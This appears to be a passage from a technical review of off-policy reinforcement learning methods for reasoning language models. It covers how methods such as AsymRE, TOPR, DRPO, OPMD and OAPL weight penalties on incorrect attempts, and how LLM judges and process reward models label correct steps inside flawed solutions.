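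Arnal and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 answers with random rewards between 0 and 1, where the behaviour policy's mean reward was about 0.54. Many answers kept some probability when the baseline was even slightly below the mean, but all except one vanished when it was at the mean. Refreshing the data didn't bring them back. Over 40 rounds, each using data generated by the previous round's final policy, runs with a baseline at or above the mean stayed stuck on an inferior answer. Runs with baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 also ended with lower rewards than those with baselines of 0.5 or less. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be lower the longer a model trains between refreshes, although a very low one slows learning.

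Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH, with eight attempts per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. An old copy of the model, updated every 250 training steps, generated the attempts. Training accuracy tended to rise as the baseline approached the mean reward from below, and test accuracy rose too, though less clearly. Both collapsed once the baseline reached the mean, and they collapsed sooner with higher baselines. In a repeat with Llama 8B, all seven runs with the baseline at the mean collapsed, while lowering it by 0.1 made training more stable. AsymRE with this lower baseline also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy on the same schedule, though they say that firm conclusions need further testing.

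Lowering the baseline by 0.1 has a small effect. In the counting problem, rewards of +1 and −1 have a mean of −0.5, so the lowered baseline is −0.6. Each of the two correct attempts gets a weight of 1.6 and each of the six incorrect ones gets −0.4. The total weights are 3.2 and 2.4 in size, so the ratio of incorrect to correct falls from 1 to 0.75.

When every attempt at a problem fails, the mean reward is −1 and the shift lowers the baseline to −1.1, so each incorrect attempt gets a weight of +0.1 and becomes more likely. Yao and colleagues split AsymRE's loss into two parts, which helps explain this. One part is the plain update with the mean baseline, and the other imitates every stored attempt, right or wrong, with a weight equal to the shift. With enough attempts, the second part amounts to KL regularisation towards the behaviour policy, so imitating failures helps keep the model close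 to that policy, though it teaches the model nothing about the problem.

### Fading the penalty as it takes effect

Lowering the baseline weakens a penalty by the same amount on every pass. TOPR, the rule that Le Roux and colleagues propose, starts with the full penalty and weakens it as the attempt becomes less likely. It multiplies the penalty by the attempt's importance ratio, capped at 1:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\Bigg[\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{i\ \text{incorrect}} \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)},\, 1\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Bigg]$$

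When an incorrect attempt becomes a hundred times less likely, its penalty falls to a hundredth of the original, which is about the average penalty it would receive with fresh data.

The objective also has an upper bound again. Once the ratio is below the cap, an incorrect attempt contributes $-\pi(y \mid x)$ instead of $-\mu(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$. In the earlier example, lowering the attempt's probability from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ now adds about $10^{-10}$ to the objective instead of 2.3. Le Roux and colleagues prove that putting any fixed floor above zero on the ratio removes the bound.

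Correct attempts keep a weight of 1 whatever their probability. An importance ratio would make the model slow to learn correct attempts that it seldom writes. Le Roux and colleagues tested this against a version that applies the capped ratio to both kinds of attempt. The two versions did equally well when correct attempts carried most of the weight. When incorrect attempts dominated, the penalties also dragged down the probability of correct attempts, and only TOPR recovered. (The other version's single best score was slightly higher.)

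The cap matters mainly when more of the attempts are incorrect and larger gradients are allowed. In the standard set-up, where about a third of the attempts were incorrect and the software limited each gradient's size to 1.0, uncapped ratios did as well as TOPR. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the share of incorrect attempts to 60% and the gradient limit to 100. TOPR still improved on the original model, but with uncapped ratios, 31% of the model's outputs were bad by the end of training, compared with 12% for the original model.

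TOPR may work less well on long attempts, because its importance ratio is a product over all tokens. Le Roux and colleagues limited attempts to 512 tokens. If each token's probability falls by 0.1%, the ratio for 512 tokens is about 0.6, so most of the penalty remains. For 10,000 tokens, the ratio is about 0.00005. On long reasoning, TOPR may therefore stop penalising incorrect attempts after a very small change in the model, and then behave almost like rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

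### Where clipping and DPO leave the penalty

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO takes its clipping, stops penalising a token once its probability falls below 80% of its original value, given the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. This prevents some runaway penalties but also ends learning early. In the GSM8K experiment of Le Roux and colleagues, PPO made little progress because most of the data soon left the permitted range.

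GRPO combines clipping with importance ratios, and Yao and colleagues find that clipping matters much more. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the ratios made almost no difference, whereas training without clipping collapsed. Widening the clipping range to between 0.4 and 3.0 sped up learning in every setting, and reduced stability only with the fixed store of attempts from the initial model.

Clipping has two other limitations. One is that it has no effect on the first update on a new batch, because every ratio is then exactly 1. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that a large first step can move the policy far from where it started, and that clipping can't move it back.

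The other gap comes from judging each token separately. Tian and colleagues traced a collapse to penalties on text that follows a token the model has almost stopped writing. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, derive the exact correction, the product of the ratios of all tokens up to the current one. That product is too unstable for long attempts, so they instead multiply each token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens. A token that follows improbable text then has less influence, even if its own ratio is normal. On three Qwen3 models trained with delayed data, this gave more stable training and higher peak scores than GRPO and three related methods.

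DPO does reduce its penalties, but slowly. It works on pairs of a correct attempt $y^+$ and an incorrect one $y^-$ and maximises

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\mu(y^+ \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\mu(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the policy stays near $\mu$. The gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-u)$, with $u$ standing for the expression inside the large brackets. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and a correct attempt whose probability hasn't changed, a thousandfold fall in the incorrect attempt's probability lowers this factor only from 0.5 to 0.33. TOPR would divide the penalty by a thousand.

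This may help explain the order of the results on GSM8K, where Le Roux and colleagues compared four methods over one pass through stored attempts. The plain update collapsed, PPO stalled, DPO did better, and TOPR reached the highest accuracy. Only TOPR greatly reduced the share of outputs without a readable final answer. The effect was larger when they used TOPR to train a model to check MATH solutions. Unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%, and correct verdicts rose from 32.6% to 70.9%.

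### How much negative weight is best

Arnal and colleagues advise putting more weight on correct attempts, while Le Roux and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on incorrect ones. To compare the two, we need the share of the total weight that correct attempts carry. With rewards of +1 and −1, a proportion $p$ of correct attempts and a baseline $c$, each correct attempt has a weight of $1-c$ and each incorrect one a penalty of $1+c$. Le Roux and colleagues define the effective share of correct attempts as

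$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1 + (1-2p)\,c}$$

The denominator is the total weight of both kinds of attempt.

In the counting problem, $p = 0.25$. A baseline of $c = -0.5$, the mean reward, gives each correct attempt a weight of 1.5 and each incorrect one a penalty of 0.5, so the correct attempts' share of the total absolute weight is $\tilde p = 0.375/0.75 = 0.5$. A baseline of −1 raises this share to 1, which discards the incorrect attempts, and a baseline of +0.5 lowers it to 0.1.

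Le Roux and colleagues found that the best share of correct attempts for training on GSM8K was 10–20%, whether 10% or 50% of the stored attempts were correct. The best range was the same on MATH. Choosing which attempts to train on worked slightly but consistently better than using the baseline to reach the same share. Anna Karenina sampling, which keeps one correct attempt per problem, fits this range because GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so at most 15% of the attempts in a batch of 50,000 could be correct.

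The mean baseline always gives an effective share of 50%. AsymRE therefore needs a share above 50% to remain stable, while TOPR does best far below it. Importance ratios partly explain this difference. The formula for $\tilde p$ leaves them out, so it describes the balance at the start of training, when every ratio is 1. At a share of 10%, the penalties initially have nine times the weight of the correct attempts, but they have less weight once the average ratio on incorrect attempts is under one ninth. For a 512-token attempt, this takes an average fall of about 0.4% in each token's probability. AsymRE's penalties keep their initial weight, so its starting balance has to be safe for the entire run.

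More negative weight improved accuracy in both sets of experiments. With AsymRE, accuracy rose as the baseline approached the mean, which increased the negative weight, until training became unstable. Fading the penalties moves the point of instability, which allows stronger penalties early on.

Problem difficulty probably accounts for part of the remaining difference. AsymRE sets a separate baseline for each problem, but Le Roux and colleagues used one baseline for all problems. Raising that shared baseline shifts weight towards hard problems, where most failures occur. They suggest that this helps the model generalise by evening out performance between easy and hard problems. Some of the benefit that TOPR appears to get from incorrect attempts may therefore come from the extra weight on hard problems. Another explanation they give is that correct and incorrect attempts have partly cancelling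 effects on the probabilities of attempts outside the sample, so an update that includes both kinds changes the rest of the policy less.

### Leaving recent mistakes at full strength

TOPR begins to weaken a penalty as soon as the attempt becomes less likely than it was under the behaviour policy. Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO), from Huo and colleagues, waits until the attempt's probability falls below a chosen threshold $\pi_0$. It multiplies each penalty by

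$$\min\left\{1,\; \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0}\right)^{\kappa}\right\}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply the penalty fades. TOPR is the special case where $\kappa = 1$ and the threshold is the attempt's original probability. DRPO is intended to keep penalties on mistakes that the model still makes and remove those on mistakes it has already abandoned.

Under DRPO, repeated penalties still lower an attempt's probability, but only in proportion to $t^{-1/\kappa}$, where $t$ is the number of updates, whereas under a constant penalty the probability eventually falls exponentially. With $\kappa = 1$, ten times as many updates make the attempt about a tenth as likely. For normally distributed policies, Huo and colleagues prove that DRPO keeps the policy within a bounded distance of the correct attempts for any fixed negative-to-positive ratio. Multiplying all penalties by a constant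 does this only if the constant brings the ratio below 1.

For language models, Huo and colleagues measure how unlikely an attempt is by its average per-token surprisal, so length alone doesn't remove the penalty. They tested DRPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on their fixed dataset of arithmetic puzzles, called Countdown.

| Method | Solved within eight tries | Solved with the most likely answer | Valid expressions |
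|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | 15.7% | 7.6% | 99.4% |
| TOPR variant | 14.4% | 7.5% | 99.1% |
| AsymRE | 14.4% | 6.8% | 99.5% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 2.3% | 66.2% |

Training on correct expressions alone reached 14.0% within eight tries, and reducing all penalties by a constant factor reached 14.2%. DRPO gained 1.7 points over discarding, in a comparison that used two runs per setting and reported each method's best setting. AsymRE and the TOPR variant barely improved on discarding. The TOPR variant fits its own reference model during training instead of using the frozen behaviour policy, so its score is weak evidence about the original method. DPO started from a different model, which had already had a short round of supervised training.

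The data may also be unfavourable to penalties in general, because a program wrote the incorrect expressions and penalising them may do little to correct the model's own mistakes. A threshold could help more with a model's own attempts, or less if most of them are too long for one average to describe well.

### Pulling the policy back

The methods so far can reduce a penalty to zero, but they don't reverse it. KL regularisation does. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was an early large-scale example. Its training method, Online Policy Mirror Descent (OPMD), adds a squared penalty on any change in an attempt's log-probability. In the form that Yao and colleagues give, the weight on attempt $i$ becomes

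$$r_i - \bar r - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the version of the model that wrote the attempts. In the counting problem, an incorrect attempt starts with a weight of −0.25. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight reaches zero when the attempt is about 8% as likely as it was originally. If its probability falls further, the weight turns positive and pushes the attempt back up.

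The next table compares how strongly the methods penalise an incorrect attempt after its probability has fallen. The entries are multiples of the starting penalty, and a negative entry means the method pushes the probability up. DPO and OPMD use $\lambda = 0.1$, and DRPO uses $\kappa = 1$ with a threshold at a tenth of the original probability.

| Method | At a tenth of the original probability | At a thousandth |
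|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty, AsymRE | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| DRPO | 1 | 0.01 |
| TOPR | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| PPO clipping | 0 | 0 |
| OPMD | 0.08 | −1.8 |

A stable update can still settle on the wrong policy. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of off-policy updates, training stays at the best policy only with importance ratios for whole attempts or with KL regularisation. The ratios vary too much to be practical for long reasoning, and KL regularisation without them needs a baseline that, at the best policy, equals its *soft value*. When the reference model is also the behaviour policy, the soft value is

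$$V^* = \lambda \log \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

$V^*$ is the adjusted reward, meaning the reward minus the KL term, that all attempts share at the best regularised policy. A trainer doesn't need to know $V^*$ in advance. It equals the mean of the adjusted rewards at that policy, so the trainer can subtract the group mean of the *adjusted* rewards instead. Cao and colleagues show that this update reduces the variance of the adjusted rewards among the stored attempts. It lowers an incorrect attempt's probability only until that attempt's adjusted reward has risen to match the others.

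OPMD subtracts the mean of the raw rewards, which is close to $V^*$ only when $\lambda$ is large. For a success rate of 25% and $\lambda = 0.1$, the raw mean is 0.25 and $V^*$ is about 0.86. If there are only two possible answers, one correct and one incorrect, OPMD settles at a policy that is right about 95% of the time, while subtracting $V^*$ instead gives a policy that is right more than 99.9% of the time. A short training run may stop well before reaching either policy, so the difference could be small in practice.

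The guarantee relies on deterministic transitions, meaning the current text and the next token fully determine the next state. This holds for ordinary reasoning, but not for an agent that calls a search engine with unpredictable results.

### A lower baseline as pessimism

If the data don't cover everything the candidate policies might write, training with the adjusted mean could select a policy that seems good only because the data contain no evidence against it. The usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning is *pessimism*, which means assuming the worst about anything the data don't cover.

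Lowering the baseline limits the penalty on incorrect attempts. Cao and colleagues add AsymRE's baseline shift to the KL-regularised update and show that, under certain conditions, the result solves a two-player game. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses the reward function that makes this policy look worst while staying consistent with the stored rewards. A policy can do well in this game only if the data support it. The data therefore need to cover only the comparison policy, such as the best one, rather than every candidate.

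This gives AsymRE a better justification than the intuition that another model's failures are less informative, but it doesn't explain the collapses that Arnal and colleagues observed. The proof requires KL regularisation, which their objective lacked. The theorem's shift is also much smaller than theirs and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of problems in the store. For 10,000 problems with eight attempts each, it is about 0.004, whereas Arnal and colleagues' shift of 0.1 is 0.05 when converted to rewards of 0 and 1. Any shift also makes the best policy only approximately stationary, so a larger shift protects against gaps in the data but makes the end point less accurate.

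### Large models

Lu and colleagues trained PCL-Reasoner-V1.5, a mathematics model with 32 billion parameters, on a fixed store of attempts. An earlier version of the model wrote eight attempts at each of 6,068 difficult problems. After filtering, 30,215 attempts remained, and slightly more than half were incorrect. Correct attempts received a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, with no baseline, so the negative weight slightly exceeded the positive weight.

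Their loss uses probabilities in place of log-probabilities:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i r_i\, \tilde\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \tilde\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \Big(\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This mean lies between 0 and 1, so the loss is bounded. The gradient contains $\tilde\pi$ as a factor, so the penalty shrinks as the attempt becomes less likely. If the geometric mean falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the penalty shrinks by only 11%, whereas TOPR's penalty on a long attempt would practically vanish. Unlike TOPR, this loss gives less weight to correct attempts that have low probability under the model.

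Training ran for 800 updates, or about 3.4 passes over the data. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Each test has 30 problems, so the second gain is less than half a problem. The average response grew from about 22,500 to 30,600 tokens on AIME 2024 and from 26,000 to 39,800 on AIME 2025, and the gains came mainly from long responses. The results show that a large model can train on a fixed set of equal numbers of correct and incorrect attempts without collapsing. Lu and colleagues report no run on the correct attempts alone, so it is unclear how much the penalties contributed.

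Ritter and colleagues take the KL approach with a soft value in place of OPMD's raw mean. Their method, OAPL, estimates $V^*$ from the group of attempts as $\hat V = \lambda \log\big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{r_i/\lambda}\big)$ and minimises

$$\sum_i \left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)} - (r_i - \hat V)\right)^2$$

Each attempt therefore has a finite target for its log-probability, and the update moves the log-probability towards that target. At the start, the negative weights can far outweigh the positive ones. In the counting problem with $\lambda = 0.1$, $\hat V$ is about 0.86, so each correct attempt starts with a weight of +0.14 and each incorrect one with −0.86. The six incorrect attempts together outweigh the two correct ones by almost 19 to 1. Without the pull towards $\mu$, there would be no stable equilibrium at that ratio. As with TOPR, heavy initial penalties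 are safe if they weaken soon enough.

OAPL is only partly offline. It trains on data from one version of the model, then updates the generating model and clears the store. In the programming experiments, the model being trained was up to 400 updates ahead of the one generating the data. OAPL matched or beat DeepCoder, a publicly available model trained with GRPO, on LiveCodeBench after generating about a third as many attempts. It also scored higher than GRPO with importance ratios on three sets of competition mathematics problems. The mathematics scores are averages of each run's highest accuracy, so they would not show a later decline, but Ritter and colleagues report that entropy did not collapse and that pass@k improved for $k$ from 1 to 256.

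According to Ritter and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's training deletes attempts that have a low likelihood under the current policy. For incorrect attempts, this works like DRPO, except that the penalty stops suddenly instead of fading gradually. It also resembles the filter with which Tian and colleagues prevented collapse in GRPO. Deleting an attempt stops training from repeatedly penalising its correct steps, but also from correcting its mistake.

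## Finding the correct steps inside an incorrect attempt

A trainer who wants to penalise a mistake but not the correct reasoning around it has to know which steps are correct. Labelling the steps is worthwhile only if incorrect attempts contain a useful amount of correct reasoning and people or models can locate it.

### Imitating wrong answers

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model can learn anything useful from incorrect solutions by training it to imitate them. They built two training sets from a public collection of long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Both sets covered the same problems, but one had 19,000 solutions with correct answers and the other had 19,000 with incorrect answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each set.

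| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.00% | 13.33% |
| Trained on incorrect solutions | 41.67% | 34.00% |
| Trained on correct solutions | 52.75% | 39.42% |

The incorrect solutions brought about three quarters of the improvement that the correct ones did on AIME 2024, and almost four fifths on AIME 2025. (The paper names the base version of Qwen2.5-14B as the starting point but lists the scores of the Instruct version, so the exact gains are uncertain.)

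These gains don't measure how much of the reasoning was correct, because a model can also learn useful habits from a solution that ends in a wrong answer. R1 is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-14B, and in its long solutions it checks its work and tries other approaches. Style matters in this kind of training. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares fine-tuning on solutions from two teachers, and finds that a newer version of R1 produced weaker students than gpt-oss-120b did. The paper links this to R1's habit of often branching into new approaches. Removing the solutions with the most branching improved the students by 3.6% on average. When a model trains on its own stored attempts, it has no better style to copy, so the benefit of imitating failures could be much smaller.

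In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on five models and also tested them outside the subject they had trained on. Qwen3-8B generated the solutions, about 3,600 for each set. The table shows average scores after training on mathematics. The general tests are MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), a harder version of MMLU, and a set of varied reasoning tasks.

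| Model | Maths, trained on correct | Maths, trained on incorrect | General, trained on correct | General, trained on incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Training on the incorrect solutions worked about as well in mathematics and gave scores 12 points higher on average on the general tests. When the training problems came from MMLU instead, mathematics scores were only 2 points higher with the incorrect solutions, and two of the five models did slightly worse with them.

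Tian, Ma and colleagues attribute the benefit of training on incorrect attempts to the valid reasoning in them, but they also offer another explanation. The models trained for 20 passes over a small dataset, which makes overfitting more likely. The incorrect solutions were more varied, so the models fitted them more slowly and more of their predictions stayed uncertain. Varied text could have this effect whether or not its steps were correct.

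The grading raises a larger doubt. Tian, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the incorrect solutions by type of error. It attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 in mathematics (71%) to faulty grading, meaning that either the reference answer was wrong or the program misread a correct answer. If Gemini was right, the mathematics experiment mostly compared two sets of correct solutions. The share was 23% for the MMLU problems, where the benefit outside the training subject was also much smaller.

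Di and colleagues obtained less favourable results with the three models from their DPO experiments. Fine-tuning these models on incorrect attempts after reinforcement learning lowered their average scores by 1.6, 0.3 and 1.1 points. The third model, Llama3.1-8B, scored lower on all but one of the harder tests but gained 4.7 points on school science questions, so the method may help somewhat outside mathematics. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, report that low-quality solutions broadly hurt generalisation, while long solutions with verified answers consistently helped.

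Reading incorrect attempts gives more direct evidence of correct steps than training a model to imitate them. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 solutions by three reasoning models, including R1, and used automatic checks to favour those that probably contained errors. They divided the solutions, which averaged 4,418 tokens, into about 16 sections each, and annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked the errors. Even in this selection, sections with errors were a minority. This shows that correct steps are common in flawed solutions, but not that training on them would help.

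### Finding the right answer and losing it

Yang and colleagues show a 15-step attempt at adding up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. There are 14 of them, from 105 to 196, so the correct sum is $\tfrac{14}{2} \times (105 + 196) = 7 \times 301 = 2107$.

| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the first term, the last term and the number of terms | Correct |
| 2 | Lists the terms, then adds 105 and 196 to get 299, which leads to 2093 | Incorrect |
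| 3 | Repeats the calculation with 299 | Incorrect |
| 4 | Adds the 14 terms one at a time and gets 2107 | Correct |
| 5 | Confirms 2107 as 2842 − 735 and notices the conflict with 2093 | Correct |
| 6 | Returns to 299 and 2093 without resolving the conflict | Incorrect |
| 7–14 | Continues from the false total | Incorrect |
| 15 | Answers 2093 | Incorrect |

The model found the right answer by two methods but then chose a wrong answer. A uniform penalty makes both the faulty addition and the checks in steps 4 and 5 less likely, even though a model that checks its sums this way should make fewer mistakes. Yang and colleagues say that checking and self-correction appear more often in incorrect attempts than in correct ones, partly because incorrect attempts tend to be longer.

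Each label covers a whole step, so step 2 gets a single label even though it lists all 14 terms correctly before making its addition error. Splitting the text into smaller pieces would separate the correct list from the error, but there would be more pieces to judge and less context in each.

### From text to labelled steps

The first task is to divide the attempt into steps. Splitting it at blank lines is easy but can break a thought in half or leave two arguments in one step. A language model can find better boundaries, but it may drop or change text when it writes out the steps. Training needs the original tokens because each one receives its own weight. Yang and colleagues therefore used SAT, a model that marks boundaries by meaning without changing the text. They adjusted its threshold by binary search until the number of steps fell within a reasonable range.

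A language-model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then scored every step 0 or 1 and gave a reason. Its instructions included the problem and the reference answer. A step with an explicit error, such as a miscalculation or a misreading of the problem, scores 0. Two further rules cover the steps after an error:

- *Error propagation:* a step that builds on an earlier error, without correcting it or starting a new and correct approach, also scores 0.
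- *Error termination:* a step that corrects the earlier error, or starts a new and correct approach, scores 1.

In the example, the first rule explains the label on step 3, which repeats the total of 299, and the second explains the label on step 4. Without the second rule, a judge might treat everything after the first mistake as worthless. Many older methods for collecting step labels did roughly this by keeping an incorrect solution only up to its first error.

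The first rule is more debatable. Tian, Ma and colleagues print an attempt to calculate a car's average speed from a graph. It correctly counts five hours but reads each grid line as 40 miles instead of 20, so it finds 320 miles and answers 64 miles per hour instead of 32. They describe the reasoning after the misreading as structurally correct, and dividing the total distance by the total time is the right method. Under the propagation rule, that division scores 0 because its input is wrong, so training would penalise a method the model should keep using.

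The second labeller was a *process reward model* (PRM), a model trained to score each reasoning step instead of only the final answer. Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen family. Given the problem and the steps so far, it scores the latest step between 0 and 1. They counted a step as correct if it scored above 0.6, a threshold they chose because it agreed most with the judge.

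A step counted as correct only if both labellers accepted it. This rule is strict because accepting a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a correct one. A rejected correct step keeps the full penalty it would have received anyway, whereas training penalises an accepted wrong step less, or even rewards it when the mining coefficient β is negative. If each labeller accepts 80% of correct steps and 30% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept a step lowers these rates to 64% and 9%. The rule would filter out fewer wrong steps if the labellers tended to make the same mistakes.

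### How much the two labellers agree

Of the 118 million tokens in the incorrect attempts, the judge placed 65 million in correct steps and the PRM placed 38 million there, including 26 million that both placed there. The judge alone therefore placed $65 - 26 = 39$ million in correct steps, and the PRM alone placed $38 - 26 = 12$ million. They disagreed on 51 million tokens, or 43% of the total.

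| | PRM: correct | PRM: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 26M | 39M |
| Judge: incorrect | 12M | 41M |

The judge accepted 55% of the tokens and the PRM accepted 32%, so two unrelated labellers with these rates would agree on 48% of the tokens by chance. The judge and the PRM actually agreed on 57%. This gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, even though Yang and colleagues tuned the threshold to make the two labellers agree.

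Such low agreement means that at least one labeller is often wrong, or that they measure different things. It doesn't show which labeller is better, because Yang and colleagues report no comparison with human labels for these attempts. Training on the consensus labels gave the best average score, but it was only a fraction of a point higher than with the PRM alone.

### How well models locate errors

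Other tests help show how reliable each kind of labeller is. ProcessBench, which Yang and colleagues cite as their reason for choosing the PRM, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on flawless ones. A model with 90% on one and 50% on the other scores 64%, and a model that labels every solution flawless scores 0.

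In a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), the Qwen PRM still had the best overall result on ProcessBench, helped by large-scale training on step labels. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are inferred by a program rather than collected from annotators, scored very low. However, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM with no step labels. On all four sets of problems, this PRM located first errors better than the same base model used as a judge.

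Finding the first error is only part of what a trainer needs. In the multiples-of-7 attempt, a labeller could pass the ProcessBench test by identifying step 2, even if it misjudged the recovery in steps 4 and 5. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested recovery separately in *Beyond the First Error*. They gave three PRMs two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no errors and one in which the model made mistakes and then corrected them. The Qwen PRM classified 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones as correct. Another PRM, Math-Shepherd, classified 79% and 27% as correct. This paper preceded the study of the 118 million tokens, has the same first author and introduced similar rules for how errors spread and end.

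They also had OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators label each step of 800 solutions, and compared the PRMs' judgements with these labels. *Precision* is the share of accepted steps that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts.

| PRM | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63% | 97% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 86% | 38% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 94% | 35% |
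| Trained on labels from the new rules | 85% | 81% |

More than a third of the steps that the Qwen PRM accepted were wrong. Low precision is the more harmful fault when the aim is to spare correct steps, so requiring a judge's agreement makes sense with a PRM this lenient. The PRM was much stricter on the 118 million tokens, accepting fewer than the judge did. This may be because the threshold was higher or because all of these attempts ended in a wrong answer. Either way, a PRM's precision on one set of solutions is a poor guide to its precision on another.

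Long solutions are harder to judge. He and colleagues asked models to find every section with an error in their collection. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 40.8% for the erroneous sections. The best PRM, Qwen's, scored 29.2%, and the section it rated lowest contained a real error about half the time. The judges' scores fell as solutions grew longer, while the PRMs' scores were steadier but lower. Most models were best at detecting miscalculations and worst at detecting a bad strategy. Models also tended to judge their own solutions less well than other models' solutions, with a drop of 36% for R1, which is a reason not to use the trained model as its own judge.

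Those judges date from early 2025 or before, and later ones do better, at least on other tests. *MedPRMBench* (2026) covers medical reasoning and averages two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% without special training, while the open models tested as judges averaged 54–55%. A specialised medical PRM detected 83.8% of the wrong steps but marked so many correct steps as wrong that its overall score was only 56.1%. With a labeller like that, most steps in an incorrect attempt would still be penalised, as they are under a uniform penalty. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may well label steps better, and Yang and colleagues' judge had the advantage of seeing the reference answer.

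### Measuring a step by what follows it

The alternative to judging the text is to measure how a step changes the chance of success. Let $V(h)$ be the probability that the model reaches a correct answer when it continues from the partial attempt $h$. The value of the next step $s$ is the difference it makes:

$$\Delta(s) = V(h, s) - V(h)$$

A positive value means that the step made success more likely. A trainer can estimate this value without a judge of reasoning by sampling $n$ continuations from before the step and $n$ from after it, grading them with the verifier, and subtracting the success rate before the step from the success rate after it.

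The trouble is noise. If the success rate is $p$ at both points, each estimate has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, and the variances add up when we subtract. The standard error of the difference is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{16}} \approx 0.18$$

for 16 continuations at each point and a success rate near one half. A step would have to change the chance of success by about 0.35 to stand out clearly. If a good step raises the chance from 0.45 to 0.55, the estimated effect will be zero or negative about a third of the time.

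In October 2026, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, measured how often this matters in practice. They used three reasoning models, five sets of competition problems and 16 continuations at each point. Only 24.0% of the differences between neighbouring points were large enough to tell apart from noise for Qwen3-14B, 18.7% for gpt-oss-20b and 2.3% for a distilled version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. (The figure for gpt-oss-20b is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3% to 47%.)

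One attempt by Qwen3-14B shows why. The estimated chance of success fell from 0.89 at the start to 0.19 at the end, but no single step produced a drop that they could distinguish from noise. The average change was about −0.05 per step. To detect a change of that size with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, requires

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}600$$

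continuations at each point.

Sampling even 16 continuations per step would take a lot of computation for a large store. Yang and colleagues had 66,208 attempts, of which 14,896 were incorrect. If each incorrect attempt had 15 steps, like the one about multiples of 7, 16 continuations per step would come to about 3.6 million, or 54 times the number of attempts in the store. An offline store is meant to avoid generating that much. Yang, He and colleagues used about 23,040 GPU-hours to sample eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps.

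Many PRMs learn from a cruder version of these measurements, in which a step counts as correct if any continuation from it succeeds. Reasoning models can often recover from a mistake, which makes this rule unreliable. If a model recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time, and eight continuations are sampled, the step has a $1 - 0.7^8 \approx 94\%$ chance of counting as correct. If a problem is so hard that even a perfect step leads to success only 5% of the time, that step will count as incorrect about two times in three with the same eight continuations.

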